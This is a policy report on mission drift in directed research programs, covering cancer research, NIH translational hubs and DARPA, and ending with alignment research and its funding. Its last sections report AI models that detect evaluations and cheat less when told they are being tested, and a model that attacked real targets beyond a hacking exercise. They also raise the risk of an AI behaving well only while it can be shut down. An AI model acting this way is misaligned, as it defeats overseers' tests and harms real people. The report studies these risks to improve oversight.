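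Researchers did develop vaccines that prevent cancer, against hepatitis B in the early 1980s and human papillomavirus in 2006, but largely outside the program. The mission was achievable, but the program had spent most of its effort on the wrong viruses. That was partly bad luck, since nobody in the 1960s knew which viruses to study.

Good evidence later led the program to shift from hunting viruses to studying how cancer develops, and imatinib shows that this work could produce treatments. But the program's leaders never formally announced that they were giving up the original search.

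### The case for undirected research

Stories like this are the usual evidence for the broader claim that science does more good when nobody directs it toward a goal. Vannevar Bush argued that wartime advances had relied on basic research done before the war, and that nobody can plan basic research well. Sampat quotes Cassius Van Slyke, who ran the first NIH grants program, as writing in 1946 that in normal research "the bypaths quite often lead to more important findings" than the main roads do.

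The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the best-known theoretical case in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He compared scientists to people working together on a jigsaw puzzle. Each one watches which pieces the others fit and then looks for the next. If they all had to wait for one person's instructions, they could work no faster than that person. Polanyi also recalled that in January 1945, seven months before the atomic bomb was used, he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a radio program for practical uses of the theory of relativity, and neither could think of one.

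The story illustrates well how badly experts predict uses, but the people who built the bomb worked in one of the most tightly directed programs in history. Bush's own wartime agency also directed medical research, and Sampat credits it with the mass production of penicillin and new treatments for malaria.

Three studies tried to settle the matter by starting from successful technologies and tracing the research behind them.

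| Study | What it traced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight (Department of Defense, 1960s) | About 700 advances behind 20 weapons systems, mostly after 1945 | 91% technology, 9% science; 0.3% of all the advances were undirected science |
| TRACES (for the National Science Foundation, 1968) | About 340 events behind five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the videotape recorder, over 50 years or more | 70% research with no mission, 20% mission-oriented research, 10% development |
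| Comroe and Dripps (1976) | 529 key articles behind ten advances in heart and lung medicine | 41% had no clinical aim; 62% were basic research |

Hindsight and TRACES could have reached different results without bias, although each result suited the agency that paid for it. TRACES found that research with no mission was most common 20 to 30 years before an innovation, and Hindsight mostly did not look that far back. Weapons also depend on more engineering than the pill does. The studies defined basic research differently too. Comroe and Dripps counted any research into underlying mechanisms as basic, whatever its purpose. By their figures, at least 21 percent of the key articles were basic research with a clinical aim, the kind Stokes later placed in Pasteur's quadrant.

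Experts also had to decide which events were important. Grant, Green and Mason re-examined the work of Comroe and Dripps in 2003 and concluded that it was not repeatable, reliable or valid.

A more basic problem is that all three studies started with successes and left out the research that led nowhere. In one study, 41 percent of key articles had no clinical aim. If 80 percent of all research articles at the time had none, then an article with a clinical aim was nearly six times as likely to turn out to be important as one without. If only 20 percent had none, an article without a clinical aim was nearly three times as likely. These two cases would support opposite policies, and the study doesn't have the data to determine which is right.

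Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) avoided this by starting with more than 365,000 grants that NIH awarded from 1980 to 2007 and looking for patents that followed. Sampat reports that 8 percent of the grants led directly to a patent, while 31 percent produced articles that private companies' patents cited. The study found no systematic difference between basic and applied grants in how often patents cited them. This is better evidence than the three older studies provide because it includes unsuccessful grants. It is still limited, because a patent does not necessarily improve anyone's health, a citation may mean little, and NIH, an agency with a health mission, had judged even its most basic grants worth funding.

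A related study that Sampat describes estimates that an extra $10 million of NIH funding leads to 2.3 more private patents, with about half of the effect in diseases outside the funding institute's main area. A country that funds research on every disease can benefit from this, but a program with a single mission loses much of the benefit. The case for undirected research is therefore stronger for a national science budget than for a program that has promised a particular result. Such a program can still set aside a share of its budget for open-ended work if it states the share and the reason beforehand.

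### The test applied

For each program, the table applies the five questions to the change that might be called drift. The "independent" column reverses the fifth question so that "yes" is always the better answer. A dash means the mission did not change or the question does not apply.

| Program and change | Announced | New evidence | Outside approval | Route | Independent | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
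| NCI cancer program: emphasis on cell biology after 1971 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Some drift, mainly in neglecting prevention and metastasis |
| NCI drug screening: cell lines to patients' tumors, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Justified |
| NCI virus program: virus hunt to cancer biology, late 1970s | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Sensible, but never formally decided |
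| US fusion program: power plants to plasma science, 1996 | Yes | Yes (budget) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Justified reorientation |
| National Ignition Facility | – | – | – | Yes | – | No drift from its weapons mission |
| ITER | – | – | – | Yes | – | Late, not adrift |
| Human Genome Project | – | – | – | Yes | – | No drift |
| Human Brain Project: simulation to infrastructure | Partly | Yes | Yes | To the new aim only | Partly | Sensible retreat from a promise it should not have made |
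| Cancer Moonshot: new target, 2022 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Better target, too early to judge the work |
| March of Dimes: polio to birth defects, 1958–1965 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only from 1965 | No | Goal succession, with survival as a motive |
| DARPA: toward military uses, 1970s | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Justified by Congress's authority, not by evidence |
| DARPA: more basic computing research, from 1979 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Probably justified |
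| DARPA: toward wartime uses, from 2001 | Yes | Yes (war) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Justified, at an unknown cost to long-term work |
| ARPA-E: revised project milestones | No | Not recorded | No | Unclear | Partly | Impossible to tell without the reasons |
| ARPA-H and ARIA | – | – | – | – | – | Too young to judge |
| Navy nuclear propulsion: sodium to water cooling | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Justified |
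| NASA astronaut program after 1969 | Yes | Partly | Yes, on false prices | No | No | Open choices, with some goal displacement |
| Webb telescope | – | – | – | Yes | – | No drift, but a very bad cost estimate |
| Mars Sample Return: funding ended, 2026 | Yes | Yes (cost) | Yes | – | Yes | Justified, though the samples are still on Mars |

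## Repairing a program that has drifted: translational research at NIH

Since 2003, NIH has been trying to correct drift by changing what its researchers do. Its mission includes better health, but it mostly funds projects that researchers propose themselves. Sampat quotes a 1976 congressional investigation that found in NIH's peer review "a strong bias for basic scientific inquiry and a disdain for applied research." NIH could fairly answer that the system was working as designed, because it had promised scientists freedom since 1946. So the reformers needed to show that too few discoveries were reaching patients.

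### Promises that never reached patients

In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues searched the 1979 to 1983 issues of six leading journals and found 101 articles that clearly promised a new treatment or means of prevention. By October 2002, 27 of the 101 had led to a published randomized trial, and 19 to a trial with a favorable result. Five of the treatments or preventive measures were licensed for medical use, and doctors used only one of them widely.

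Nobody knows what the success rate should have been, since many promising ideas are wrong. Twenty years is also a short follow-up, given that *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites a median of 24 years between a basic discovery and the first highly cited study in people. But more time would probably not have helped most of the 101, because ideas that had not led to a human study within 10 to 12 years rarely led to one later.

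Ideas reached human tests about eight times faster if one of the original authors worked for a company. Companies may have joined the most practical projects, so this doesn't prove that they made the difference, but it does suggest that many findings stalled because nobody had the job of taking them further. The choice of which findings to take further could also be haphazard. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a review of 1,026 stroke treatments tested in animals. Those that went on to human tests had worked no better in animals than the rest.

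The best-known estimate of the problem came later, in *Avoidable waste in the production and reporting of research evidence* (Chalmers and Glasziou, 2009), which estimated that avoidable faults waste more than 85 percent of the investment in medical research. *Is 85% of health research really "wasted"?* (Glasziou and Chalmers, 2016) explained the arithmetic. Of 100 projects, researchers publish about 50. About 25 of those have reports clear enough to use, and about half of the 25 have no serious, avoidable design flaw, which leaves 12.5 usable projects.

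This calculation treats a flawed study as worthless, which is too harsh, and relies mainly on clinical trials. Glasziou and Chalmers are too optimistic when they suggest that publishing lost studies and repairing bad reports could recover up to 75 percent of the waste. If half of all studies have design flaws that nobody can fix afterward, publishing every study with a complete report would raise the usable number from 12.5 to 50 out of 100. That recovers 37.5 of the 87.5 lost studies, or about 43 percent.

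The 85 percent figure leaves out research on the wrong questions, which is its main limitation for judging drift. Chalmers and Glasziou had evidence of this problem but no way to estimate its total size. For example, only 9 percent of patients with knee arthritis wanted more research on drugs, yet over 80 percent of the trials in such patients tested drugs. Most patients with rheumatoid arthritis were more concerned about fatigue than about pain, though researchers had assumed that pain was the main problem.

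### The stages of translation

Early descriptions of translation had two steps, from the laboratory to clinical research and from clinical research to everyday practice. A 2013 review by the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, used five stages. The last column gives an example based on cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs.

| Stage | Work | Example |
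|---|---|---|
| T0 | Basic research and animal studies | Find the faulty gene and a chemical that corrects its effects |
| T1 | First tests in people | Check that the drug is safe and does something |
| T2 | Larger controlled trials | Show that patients breathe better |
| T3 | Getting proven care to the right patients | Check that clinics prescribe the drug properly |
| T4 | Effects on whole populations | Measure whether people with the disease live longer |

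Research often moves back and forth between these stages, as when a result in the clinic sends people back to the laboratory. The list is useful because it shows where a treatment can get stuck, but it also counts basic research as translational, under the label T0. A scientist who studies a gene in mice can therefore call the work translational without doing anything differently.

### The Roadmap, the hubs and the new center

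In September 2003, NIH director Elias Zerhouni announced the Roadmap for Medical Research, a set of 27 initiatives. KFF Health News' *NIH Launching $2B, 5-Year Initiative To Increase Participation in Medical Research* reports an expected cost of $2.1 billion over five years. The money came from the existing budgets of NIH's institutes. The $130 million planned for fiscal 2004 was less than half a percent of the roughly $28 billion NIH spent that year. NIH figures show that only $38 million of the first awards went to improving clinical research, while $64 million went to new tools and methods for discovery and $27 million to research teams. The Roadmap also led to a rule change allowing several scientists to share the title of principal investigator on a grant. This helped careers in team research, because universities consider that title in promotion decisions.

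The largest reform was the Clinical and Translational Science Awards (CTSA) program, which began in 2006. It funds "hubs" at universities and medical centers. The hubs provide researchers with statisticians, research nurses, help with regulations, and small grants for pilot studies, but they do not pay for large trials. The Institute of Medicine's *The CTSA Program at NIH* (2013) reports that the program grew from 12 hubs to 61 by 2012, with a total budget of $461 million. In fiscal 2011 the program supported 501 early-career researchers with doctorates and 469 trainees.

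Much of this money was not new. NIH phased out an older network of 78 clinical research centers, which had cost about $288 million in 2005, and moved its funds into the hubs. The 2012 budget was at most $173 million higher than that, and part of the increase came from existing training awards. NIH also based each hub's first grant on what its institution had received from the older programs.

In December 2011 Congress created the National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences (NCATS) to develop better methods for producing treatments and diagnostic tests. Congress also abolished the NIH center that had run the hubs and moved them to NCATS, where they took up about 80 percent of the first budget. NCATS then planned to base each hub's funding on its institution's total NIH funding. Neither this formula nor the earlier one paid a hub more for getting a treatment to patients. Universities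 still promoted people mainly for their own papers and grants, so careers changed less than budgets. The Institute of Medicine asked for new promotion standards that would also reward teamwork.

NCATS made a bigger change to the rules in 2021. According to *Distinguishing between translational science and translational research in CTSA pilot studies*, hubs' pilot studies must now investigate a principle behind some step of translation. For example, a hub could use the money to study why trials recruit patients slowly, but not just to move one promising drug forward. A better way to recruit patients could speed up trials for hundreds of diseases, so these studies could plausibly serve the mission. They would do so less directly, though, because other hubs have to adopt the method before any patient benefits. *Challenges in catalyzing and sustaining research* (2023) describes how one New York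 hub struggled to interest its own institution in such work.

### What the evaluations counted

The Institute of Medicine's committee concluded that the hubs were "contributing significantly" to clinical and translational research and were a worthwhile investment. But it had not set out to evaluate their achievements in depth, and it relied heavily on earlier evaluations, progress reports and testimony, much of it from people inside the program. It also found that the program still had no common high-level measures of success after seven years, and it asked NCATS to measure more than publications and grants.

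NCATS introduced common measures in 2015. *Building on the Translational Science Benefits Model to include team science* lists the time ethics committees took to review studies and the numbers of trainees who stayed in the field, grants won, and papers published. Tracking review time is useful because slow reviews delay trials, but none of these measures shows whether a treatment reached anyone.

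*Academic influencers* found 30,217 publications from the program's training grants and calculated that other scientists cited them twice as often as comparable NIH-funded papers. *A snapshot of translational research funded by the National Institutes of Health* classed only 13.4 percent of 40,633 hub-supported publications as translational, though that was a higher share than in the behavioral and social research it used for comparison.

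In *Metrics Producing Science*, Molldrem, Moses and colleagues argue that these evaluations both measured translational science and helped to establish it as a field and justify its funding of about half a billion dollars a year. Molldrem and colleagues work at a university with a hub, and they disclose that their critical paper will count toward the hub's targets.

*The rocky road to translational science* (Hak, Lee and Woo, 2023) is the best test so far. It looked at 115 research universities and found that winning an award did not obviously lead a university to do more translational science. The scientists the program supported directly were already doing more of it than others, and their research did not change significantly afterward. Relabeling would produce this pattern. But the study also used publications, and it defined translational science as basic science with translational features,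 so a hub that helped trials finish sooner might not show up in its results.

Some hubs have tried to do better. The hub at Tufts University, for example, began to track its effects on health and medical care (Welch, Daudelin and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing impact on health, health care, and public support*). If every hub did this in the same way, NIH could compare them on a measure close to its mission.

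### The hubs in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration removed work on diversity and health equity from existing NIH grants. The Clinical Research Forum, which speaks for clinical researchers, surveyed the 60 hubs that August. Of the 41 that replied, 26 reported cuts, mostly of 2 to 7 percent, and some had waited up to four months for notice of their awards. Hubs that had lost money had more reason to reply, so the share among all 60 may be lower.

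The White House also proposed cutting the whole NIH budget by 40 percent for fiscal 2026, but Congress did not accept the cut. The hub program had $629.5 million in 2025, about the same as in 2012 after inflation. Penn State announced a new award of $28.2 million over seven years in September 2026, and University of Kentucky's *UK Center for Clinical and Translational Science awarded $33.9 million* (2026) reported another in November. The program has therefore survived, and Penn State's award is two years longer than the first hubs' agreements. Next year's funding is less certain. Association for Clinical and Translational Science's *News from the Hill* (2026) reports that a House committee passed the health spending bill on a party-line vote in June.

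### Patients' advocates on review panels

The National Breast Cancer Coalition, a patient group led by Fran Visco, a lawyer who had had the disease, tried a different remedy ten years before the Roadmap. It persuaded Congress to spend $210 million on breast cancer research in 1993. Budget rules made it hard to move money from defense to health, so Congress gave the money to the Army. Sampat notes that the Defense Department's medical research programs explicitly try to do peer review differently from NIH.

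Since the mid-1990s, patients' advocates have had full votes on the breast cancer program's panels. One set of panels rates the science of each proposal. A second panel, which also includes advocates, chooses among the well-rated proposals and helps decide what kinds to invite. Yvonne Andejeski and colleagues studied the early panels and found that advocates' votes made little difference to most proposals' scores. The advocates may have agreed with the scientists or deferred to them. They probably have more influence on the second panel, because a call for proposals shapes what scientists offer to do.

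Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, presented this program as a model in "Saving Science," a 2016 essay in *The New Atlantis*. The essay argues against Vannevar Bush's case for undirected research. Sarewitz argued that scientists who answer only to one another produce a lot of papers, many of them unreliable, and have little reason to find out which are wrong. He credited much of the best American technology since 1945 to the Defense Department, which needed machines that worked. He wanted more research to answer to customers with real problems, because they find out when the science is bad, and he counted Visco's advocates among them.

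Defenders of undirected research can reply with the unplanned discoveries in the previous section, though these, like Sarewitz's examples, are selected successes. The comparison with military technology has another weakness. An air force soon learns whether an engine works, but an advocate on a panel may wait twenty years to learn whether a project prevented any cancers. Until then, she depends on the scientists' account of their progress.

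Without a comparison of similar proposals, nobody can say whether advocates chose better, and Sampat finds few studies of any large targeted program. The Defense program helped pay for research behind Herceptin, a breast cancer drug approved in 1998, but so did private donors and the company that made it. In 2010 Visco's coalition set a deadline of January 1, 2020, to end breast cancer. The disease still kills more than 40,000 Americans a year. The arthritis surveys suggest that patients' knowledge is most useful before proposals are chosen, when a funder decides which questions to ask and which outcomes to measure.

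### The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation

People with cystic fibrosis have a faulty gene for a protein that moves salt in and out of cells, so thick mucus builds up in their lungs. In 2000, eleven years after scientists found the gene, the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, an American charity, agreed to pay Aurora Biosciences about $40 million to look for a drug that would make the protein work. Vertex Pharmaceuticals bought Aurora the next year and continued the search.

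The Foundation paid in installments as the company reached agreed milestones, which limited how much the Foundation could lose if the science failed early. The funding, which eventually came to about $150 million, also gave the company a reason to work on a disease that had only about 30,000 American patients at the time. The researchers tested more than 200,000 chemicals on living cells, then tried the best ones on airway cells from patients, which resemble the disease more closely than mice do.

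The first drug, Kalydeco, won approval in January 2012. It helped only about 4 percent of patients, but in 2019 a combination called Trikafta extended this kind of treatment to about 90 percent. Predicted survival for Americans with cystic fibrosis rose from under 40 years around 2010 to about 60 for those born around 2020. Better general care accounts for part of the gain, but few programs in this report have been followed by so large a change in the outcome they were set up to improve.

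This success was expensive for patients and insurers, with Trikafta's list price at over $300,000 a year. In 2014 the Foundation sold its royalty rights for $3.3 billion, about 22 times what it had invested, and critics objected that a patients' charity had profited from high prices. But the money let the Foundation fund research for patients the drugs do not help.

Other funders may not be able to repeat this. Cystic fibrosis has one known genetic cause, and a funder would struggle to write useful milestones for a disease with no known target. The Foundation also already ran a national patient registry and a network of clinics that could carry out trials. It paid for other projects that produced no drug, so counting only the successes would make milestone funding look better than it is.

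### What changed patients' outcomes

The gains in cystic fibrosis resemble those that coordinated trials brought in childhood cancer. In both cases the organizers chose one group of diseases, treated most of the patients through a network, and recorded how they fared. This let them see whether a change in treatment worked and drop it if it didn't.

NIH's hubs have had no such outcome to aim for, because they serve every disease. Weber (2020), in *Cancer research*, complains that the hubs and the NCI's cancer centers concentrate resources "with limited overarching structure or research guidance." The hubs have still been useful. Ten hub institutions worked with the Foundation and Vertex on the trials behind Kalydeco, though nobody has shown how much longer the trials would have taken without them.

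On the evidence so far, NIH mostly reorganized and renamed existing work. The old clinical centers became hubs, which then became most of a new center, and the scientists they supported carried on with similar research. The services and training may have helped many trials, but NIH never collected the data to show it. Between 2006 and 2012, NIH was adding 5 to 14 hubs a year. If it had used a lottery to decide which qualified applicants started first, it could have compared early and late starters on how quickly trials enrolled patients and how many published their results.

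NCATS could still run such an experiment when it renews awards. Half of the 60 or so hubs, chosen at random, could receive part of their money only after the full results of the trials they support are published. If about half of trials are published now, as Glasziou and Chalmers estimate, NCATS could probably detect a rise to 60 percent within one seven-year award.

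## How far these precedents fit AI alignment research

NIH could at least judge its hubs by their published trials. Alignment research has no such measure that both its critics and its defenders would accept, and they have argued for years about whether most of the work addresses the problem that matters. Older research programs can help settle this argument only if alignment research shares the features that made those programs drift, and it does share some.

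### The charge against the field

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) wrote that the large majority of AI safety researchers work on problems that are easy to make progress on, rather than on problems that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives.

His main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers who each spend a few months on a problem. Alice picks eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check its answers. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and leaves for policy work. Bob picks debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He gets modest results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. If this happens often enough, most of the field ends up working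 on easy problems without anyone intending it.

Wentworth adds that many newcomers see the hard part of a problem, don't know how to start, and switch within seconds to something easier. He blames recruiting through university effective altruism clubs, because he thinks the hard problems require roughly the skills of a physics postdoc. He also imagines a company head who wants to win the race to powerful AI, needs a safety strategy, and chooses the theory that allows racing.

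Wentworth's selection story is plausible because it resembles what happened with metastasis and with understudied genes. But the critics in those fields counted grants and papers, while Wentworth offers invented people and no counts. Someone could collect the missing data by following a few hundred newcomers for five years and recording which problems they started on, who gave up and who got funded. Wentworth also accepts that selection would favor easy problems even if they were the right ones to work on, so his story could explain drift but isn't evidence that it has happened. A reviewer of the post disputed one claim that readers could check, about the background of people at MATS, a training program for alignment researchers. Only about 20 percent of those in its recent rounds had been undergraduates.

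### What the defenders reply

Defenders of work on existing models answer that researchers usually reach hard problems by solving a series of easier ones. ChatGPT was a fine-tuned GPT-3, which was a larger GPT-2, and many academics thought little of GPT-2 when it appeared. On this view, if aligning very capable systems takes ideas that nobody can yet think of, researchers can only start with the easier problems and keep checking whether the hard part has come closer. Wentworth accepted some of this in the discussion under his post. He said that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. This part of the dispute is therefore largely about how much time is left.

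Many researchers can also defend their agendas in detail. Wentworth declined to debate those defenses in his post and referred readers to earlier essays. He wrote that a researcher who loses one justification will promptly find another. This makes his theory very hard to refute, because any defense can be counted as a further rationalization. It is fairer to judge the defense on its merits. One that he lists as a rationalization is that work on near-term systems will produce AI that can solve the harder problems. This describes a route to the mission whose steps could fail visibly: researchers align a system well enough to do research, it does the research, and people check the results. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* examines this route and treats the last step as a possible barrier, because alignment research is so hard to evaluate. A researcher who has thought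 about that step is in a different position from one who has never asked how the work helps, which Wentworth considers the most common case.

The critics can't show that their own problems are the real bottleneck. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, a 2026 post, shares the complaint that most safety work misses the hard part, but notes that people agree less about what the hard part is. Its own candidate concerns reinforcement learning, the training of models by reward. Fusion planners could list their requirements because they knew what a power plant was. Without such a list, an alignment theorist can spend ten years on a hard problem that turns out not to matter, with few experiments along the way to reveal the mistake.

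Readers of the forum LessWrong reviewed the post about a year after it appeared. One scored it at −4, called most of it a complaint about other people's taste in research, and cited the researcher Leo Gao's point that most work in any field is poor and a few people do good work anyway. Another gave it +4 but thought that people with good research taste could do excellent alignment work by following their curiosity. The first reviewer still agreed that AI companies have incentives to think alignment is easy. That narrower claim is much better supported than the claim that most of the field has drifted from its mission.

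### Where the argument stood by late 2026

Models have turned out better behaved than many researchers feared. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were pretty well aligned, but he did not think this settled the harder question of how to oversee systems smarter than people. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the alignment researcher Jan Leike as saying the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't yet really superhuman. A reader replied to Hubinger's essay that today's systems do provide evidence about the difficult parts, since they show that intelligence doesn't always look like ruthless pursuit of a goal.

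Cancer researchers would recognize this as a disagreement about predictive validity. Both sides have seen the same models behave well, but they disagree about how well this predicts the behavior of later ones. Researchers at Anthropic wrote in 2025 that their measurements covered relatively surface-level properties. They thought these measurements were enough to assure the safety of chatbots, but not of the systems they expected to follow.

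### A mouse does not recognize a test

In Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky compared studying present AI systems to learn about future ones with studying human medicine using only lab mice, which is informative "only up to a point." He thought ordinary medicine was easier because each stage of drug testing predicts the next reasonably well. The record of mouse tests in cancer suggests that he overestimated how well they do, and that the comparison is closer than he intended.

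In medicine, though, clinical trials eventually show whether results in mice hold for patients. Alignment researchers can check their proxies only one step ahead, against actual use or the next model. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether publicly available conversations forecast how OpenAI's models misbehave in actual use. Researchers can also test forecasts based on one model when the next one arrives. Nobody can run the equivalent check for systems that people can't oversee. Drift is therefore harder to see, because a program could rely on a bad proxy for years without finding out.

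Unlike a mouse, an AI model can also suspect that it is in an experiment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases in one test. This doesn't show that the model believed it was being evaluated or acted on that belief. But a quick experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) shows how much such a belief can matter. In it, peralice gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

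| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated about 60 percent as often as the older one when the line was absent, and about 13 percent as often when it was present. Someone who saw only the last column would greatly overestimate how much alignment had improved. The experiment took a couple of days and the table covers one task, so the exact numbers mean little.

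Evaluation error can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models and found that all did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was true. Researchers could correct for the error if they knew its direction, but often they don't. In 43 percent of Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, the model's awareness of the test shaped a substantive choice. The company said little or nothing about how the model's behavior changed, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

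An incident in July 2026 shows how this confuses the evidence. AISI gave an earlier model, Mythos 5, a hacking exercise and left it connected to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count such behavior as important evidence even when a model reasons that none of it is real. AISI and Anthropic still disagree about whether newer models behaved better because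 of training or because they noticed the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

A model's ability to recognize tests mostly makes drift harder to see. It could also make drift more likely, because a team that earns credit for better scores may end up training models to recognize when they are being tested.

### Failures that may show only late

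Critics and defenders of the War on Cancer could at least argue over the same annual data on cancer deaths. In alignment, people may not see the most important outcome until it is too late to correct. Karnofsky compares the problem to that of King Lear, whose elder daughters flattered him until he gave them his kingdom. An AI system might behave well while people can shut it down and differently once they can't, and nobody can safely test this by giving up the ability to shut it down.

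Smaller failures do become visible, as in July 2026, and people can count them. But a count of incidents, like cancer incidence, rises when people look harder or when more people use the systems. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains the company's mix of fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and where each falls short. None of these measures the outcome as directly as a death rate does, so drift would be harder to see than it was at the NCI. It would also be more likely, because results would do less to correct teams' choices about what to work on.

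### An unknown deadline

Kennedy gave NASA until the end of the 1960s to land a person on the moon, but alignment researchers don't know how long they have before someone builds systems too capable to oversee. The choice between easy and hard problems can depend on how much time is left.

Suppose that step-by-step work on existing models would certainly solve the problem in 12 years, while a direct attack on the hard part has a 20 percent chance of solving it in 5 years and otherwise fails. Suppose also a 60 percent chance of having more than 5 years and a 30 percent chance of having more than 12. Step-by-step work then has a 30 percent chance of succeeding in time, and the direct attack has a 12 percent chance. If the chance of having more than 12 years is only 10 percent, the direct attack is slightly better, at 12 percent to 10. These figures are invented, but real estimates of the time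 left differ by at least as much.

An unknown deadline makes drift more likely, because researchers can assume whatever date suits the work they already do. It also makes drift harder to see, because there is no known date by which the program will have clearly failed.

### Funders who build the systems

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also pay for much of the research on aligning them. The NCI's virus program had a similar conflict of interest when contractors sat on the panels that reviewed their contracts, but those contractors weren't selling anything that their research might have shown to be dangerous. A company has good commercial reasons to want a product that follows instructions and doesn't embarrass it. It has much weaker reasons to fund research on systems that nobody has built, or research that might find it should slow down. This makes drift toward present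 products more likely, and also harder to see, because outsiders need the company's permission to examine much of the evidence.

The conflict doesn't determine what every employee concludes. Hubinger wrote his essay for colleagues at Anthropic before adapting it for the public, and Hsu and Arnesen publicly reported a weakness in OpenAI's own tests. The virus program's managers were much less forthcoming.

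Some safety results also make AI systems more capable. Alignment researchers helped develop the method of training models on human ratings, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into a product that millions of people wanted. An alignment team that drifts toward improving products may leave everyone else less time to make AI safe, whereas a cancer laboratory that drifts wastes money but doesn't make cancer more common. This kind of drift is more likely than in cancer research because the results are profitable, and it is harder to notice because a better product looks like progress. The overlap isn't always bad, since developers are more willing to adopt a safety method that also improves their models.

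### Where alignment research has it easier

An alignment researcher can test an idea on a current model in days, while patient-derived tumors take months to grow in mice and clinical trials take years. AISI could also recreate the July incident and test other companies' models in it, whereas a doctor can't restart a patient's treatment from the beginning. These advantages make drift easier to correct, provided someone is asking the right question. But the speed of experiments on current models also makes questions about those models more attractive.

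### Few cases, and mostly famous ones

People mostly study programs that caused a scandal or produced a breakthrough. An open letter, a mediation report and years of journalism document the Human Brain Project, while the graphene project, which mostly delivered what it promised, has received much less attention. Programs that drifted without complaint, or stayed on course without a breakthrough, are largely missing from the record. We therefore can't tell from it how common drift is, or how often programs with weak safeguards succeed anyway.

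Anyone with a view about AI can also find a precedent for it. A commenter on *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies* gives a "very revisionist" account of the Wright brothers, in which they succeeded because they learned to steer before they added an engine, while their rivals crashed. The same story could be used to defend incremental work, since the brothers learned to steer by flying gliders. Defenders of experiments on existing models point out that the steam engine came before thermodynamics. Many boilers also exploded before then and killed people, but the survivors could improve the valves, which might not be possible after a severe enough AI failure.

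The well-documented cases are few, mostly American, and not independent of one another. Several concern cancer research at the same institute, three involve NASA, and three are changes of direction at DARPA. Even if a safeguard kept only 37 percent of programs on course, three programs that adopted it would all stay on course about one time in twenty. No safeguard in these histories has even three clean successes. Also, none of the programs had to study something that might recognize when it was being tested, as an AI system might.

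## Applying the safeguards as an alignment funder or laboratory

An alignment funder has to spend this year's money without proof that any safeguard works. A sensible rule is to demand more evidence for safeguards that take more effort or could do more harm. Writing down why a milestone changed takes a minute, so it needs almost no evidence, while requiring every manager to leave after three years needs a lot because it could lose people nobody can replace.

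Suppose a foundation has £12 million to spend from January 2027 to December 2029 on detecting deception in AI models. It plans to pay each of six teams £500,000 a year, and to set aside £1.2 million for outside testing and £1.8 million for theory.

### What alignment funders do in 2026

The Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, or about £450,000 each. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, the fund has expert advisers, and its backers include governments, charities, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the total. AI companies therefore have a stake in what the fund supports, though there is no sign that they have influenced its choices.

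The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* gives the fund two goals: to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try, and to design systems that don't try. These goals describe the problem well, but without a date or a measure nobody will be able to say in 2030 whether the fund reached them.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is probably the field's largest private funder. In early 2025 it invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. Its staff choose the grants, much as DARPA's managers do. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Neither Coefficient Giving nor the Alignment Project prominently publishes fixed terms for its managers or general rules for ending a line of research, though either may have them.

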